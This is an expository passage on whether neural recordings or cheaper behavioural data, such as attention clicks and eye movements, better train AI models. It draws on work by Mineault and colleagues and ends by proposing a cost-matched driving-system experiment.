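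Brain recordings can sometimes be reused as well. Mineault and colleagues describe a model of mouse visual cortex trained on recordings from eight mice. With 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse, it predicted that mouse's neurons as well as a model trained only on 76 minutes from the same mouse. They estimate that predicting neurons well takes about 3 hours of recording in a macaque's V1 and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of vision. If this trend continues, regions that deal with social or moral questions could need very long recordings, but nobody has measured this.

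Better behavioural data may reduce the need for brain recordings. In one project that Mineault and colleagues describe, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognizing the object, and researchers trained vision models to attend to the same parts. The models became harder to fool and matched neurons in inferotemporal cortex better, although they were not trained on brain data. Clicks are inexpensive to collect and provide some information about how people reach an answer, as well as the answer.

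Current neural recording methods are unlikely to provide more information per dollar than behaviour, so the case for them rests mainly on information that behaviour can't provide at all. Mineault and colleagues' examples include skills that people can't explain, such as avoiding an accident while driving. A driver may slow down before she can say what worried her, and if asked afterwards, she may give only a plausible guess.

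A developer could test whether brain scans are worth the money by spending the same amount on two driving systems, training one on drivers' brain recordings and the other on their eye movements and when they lifted a foot from the pedal. If the second system anticipated new dangers as well as the first, the scans would have offered no advantage over the simpler measurements.
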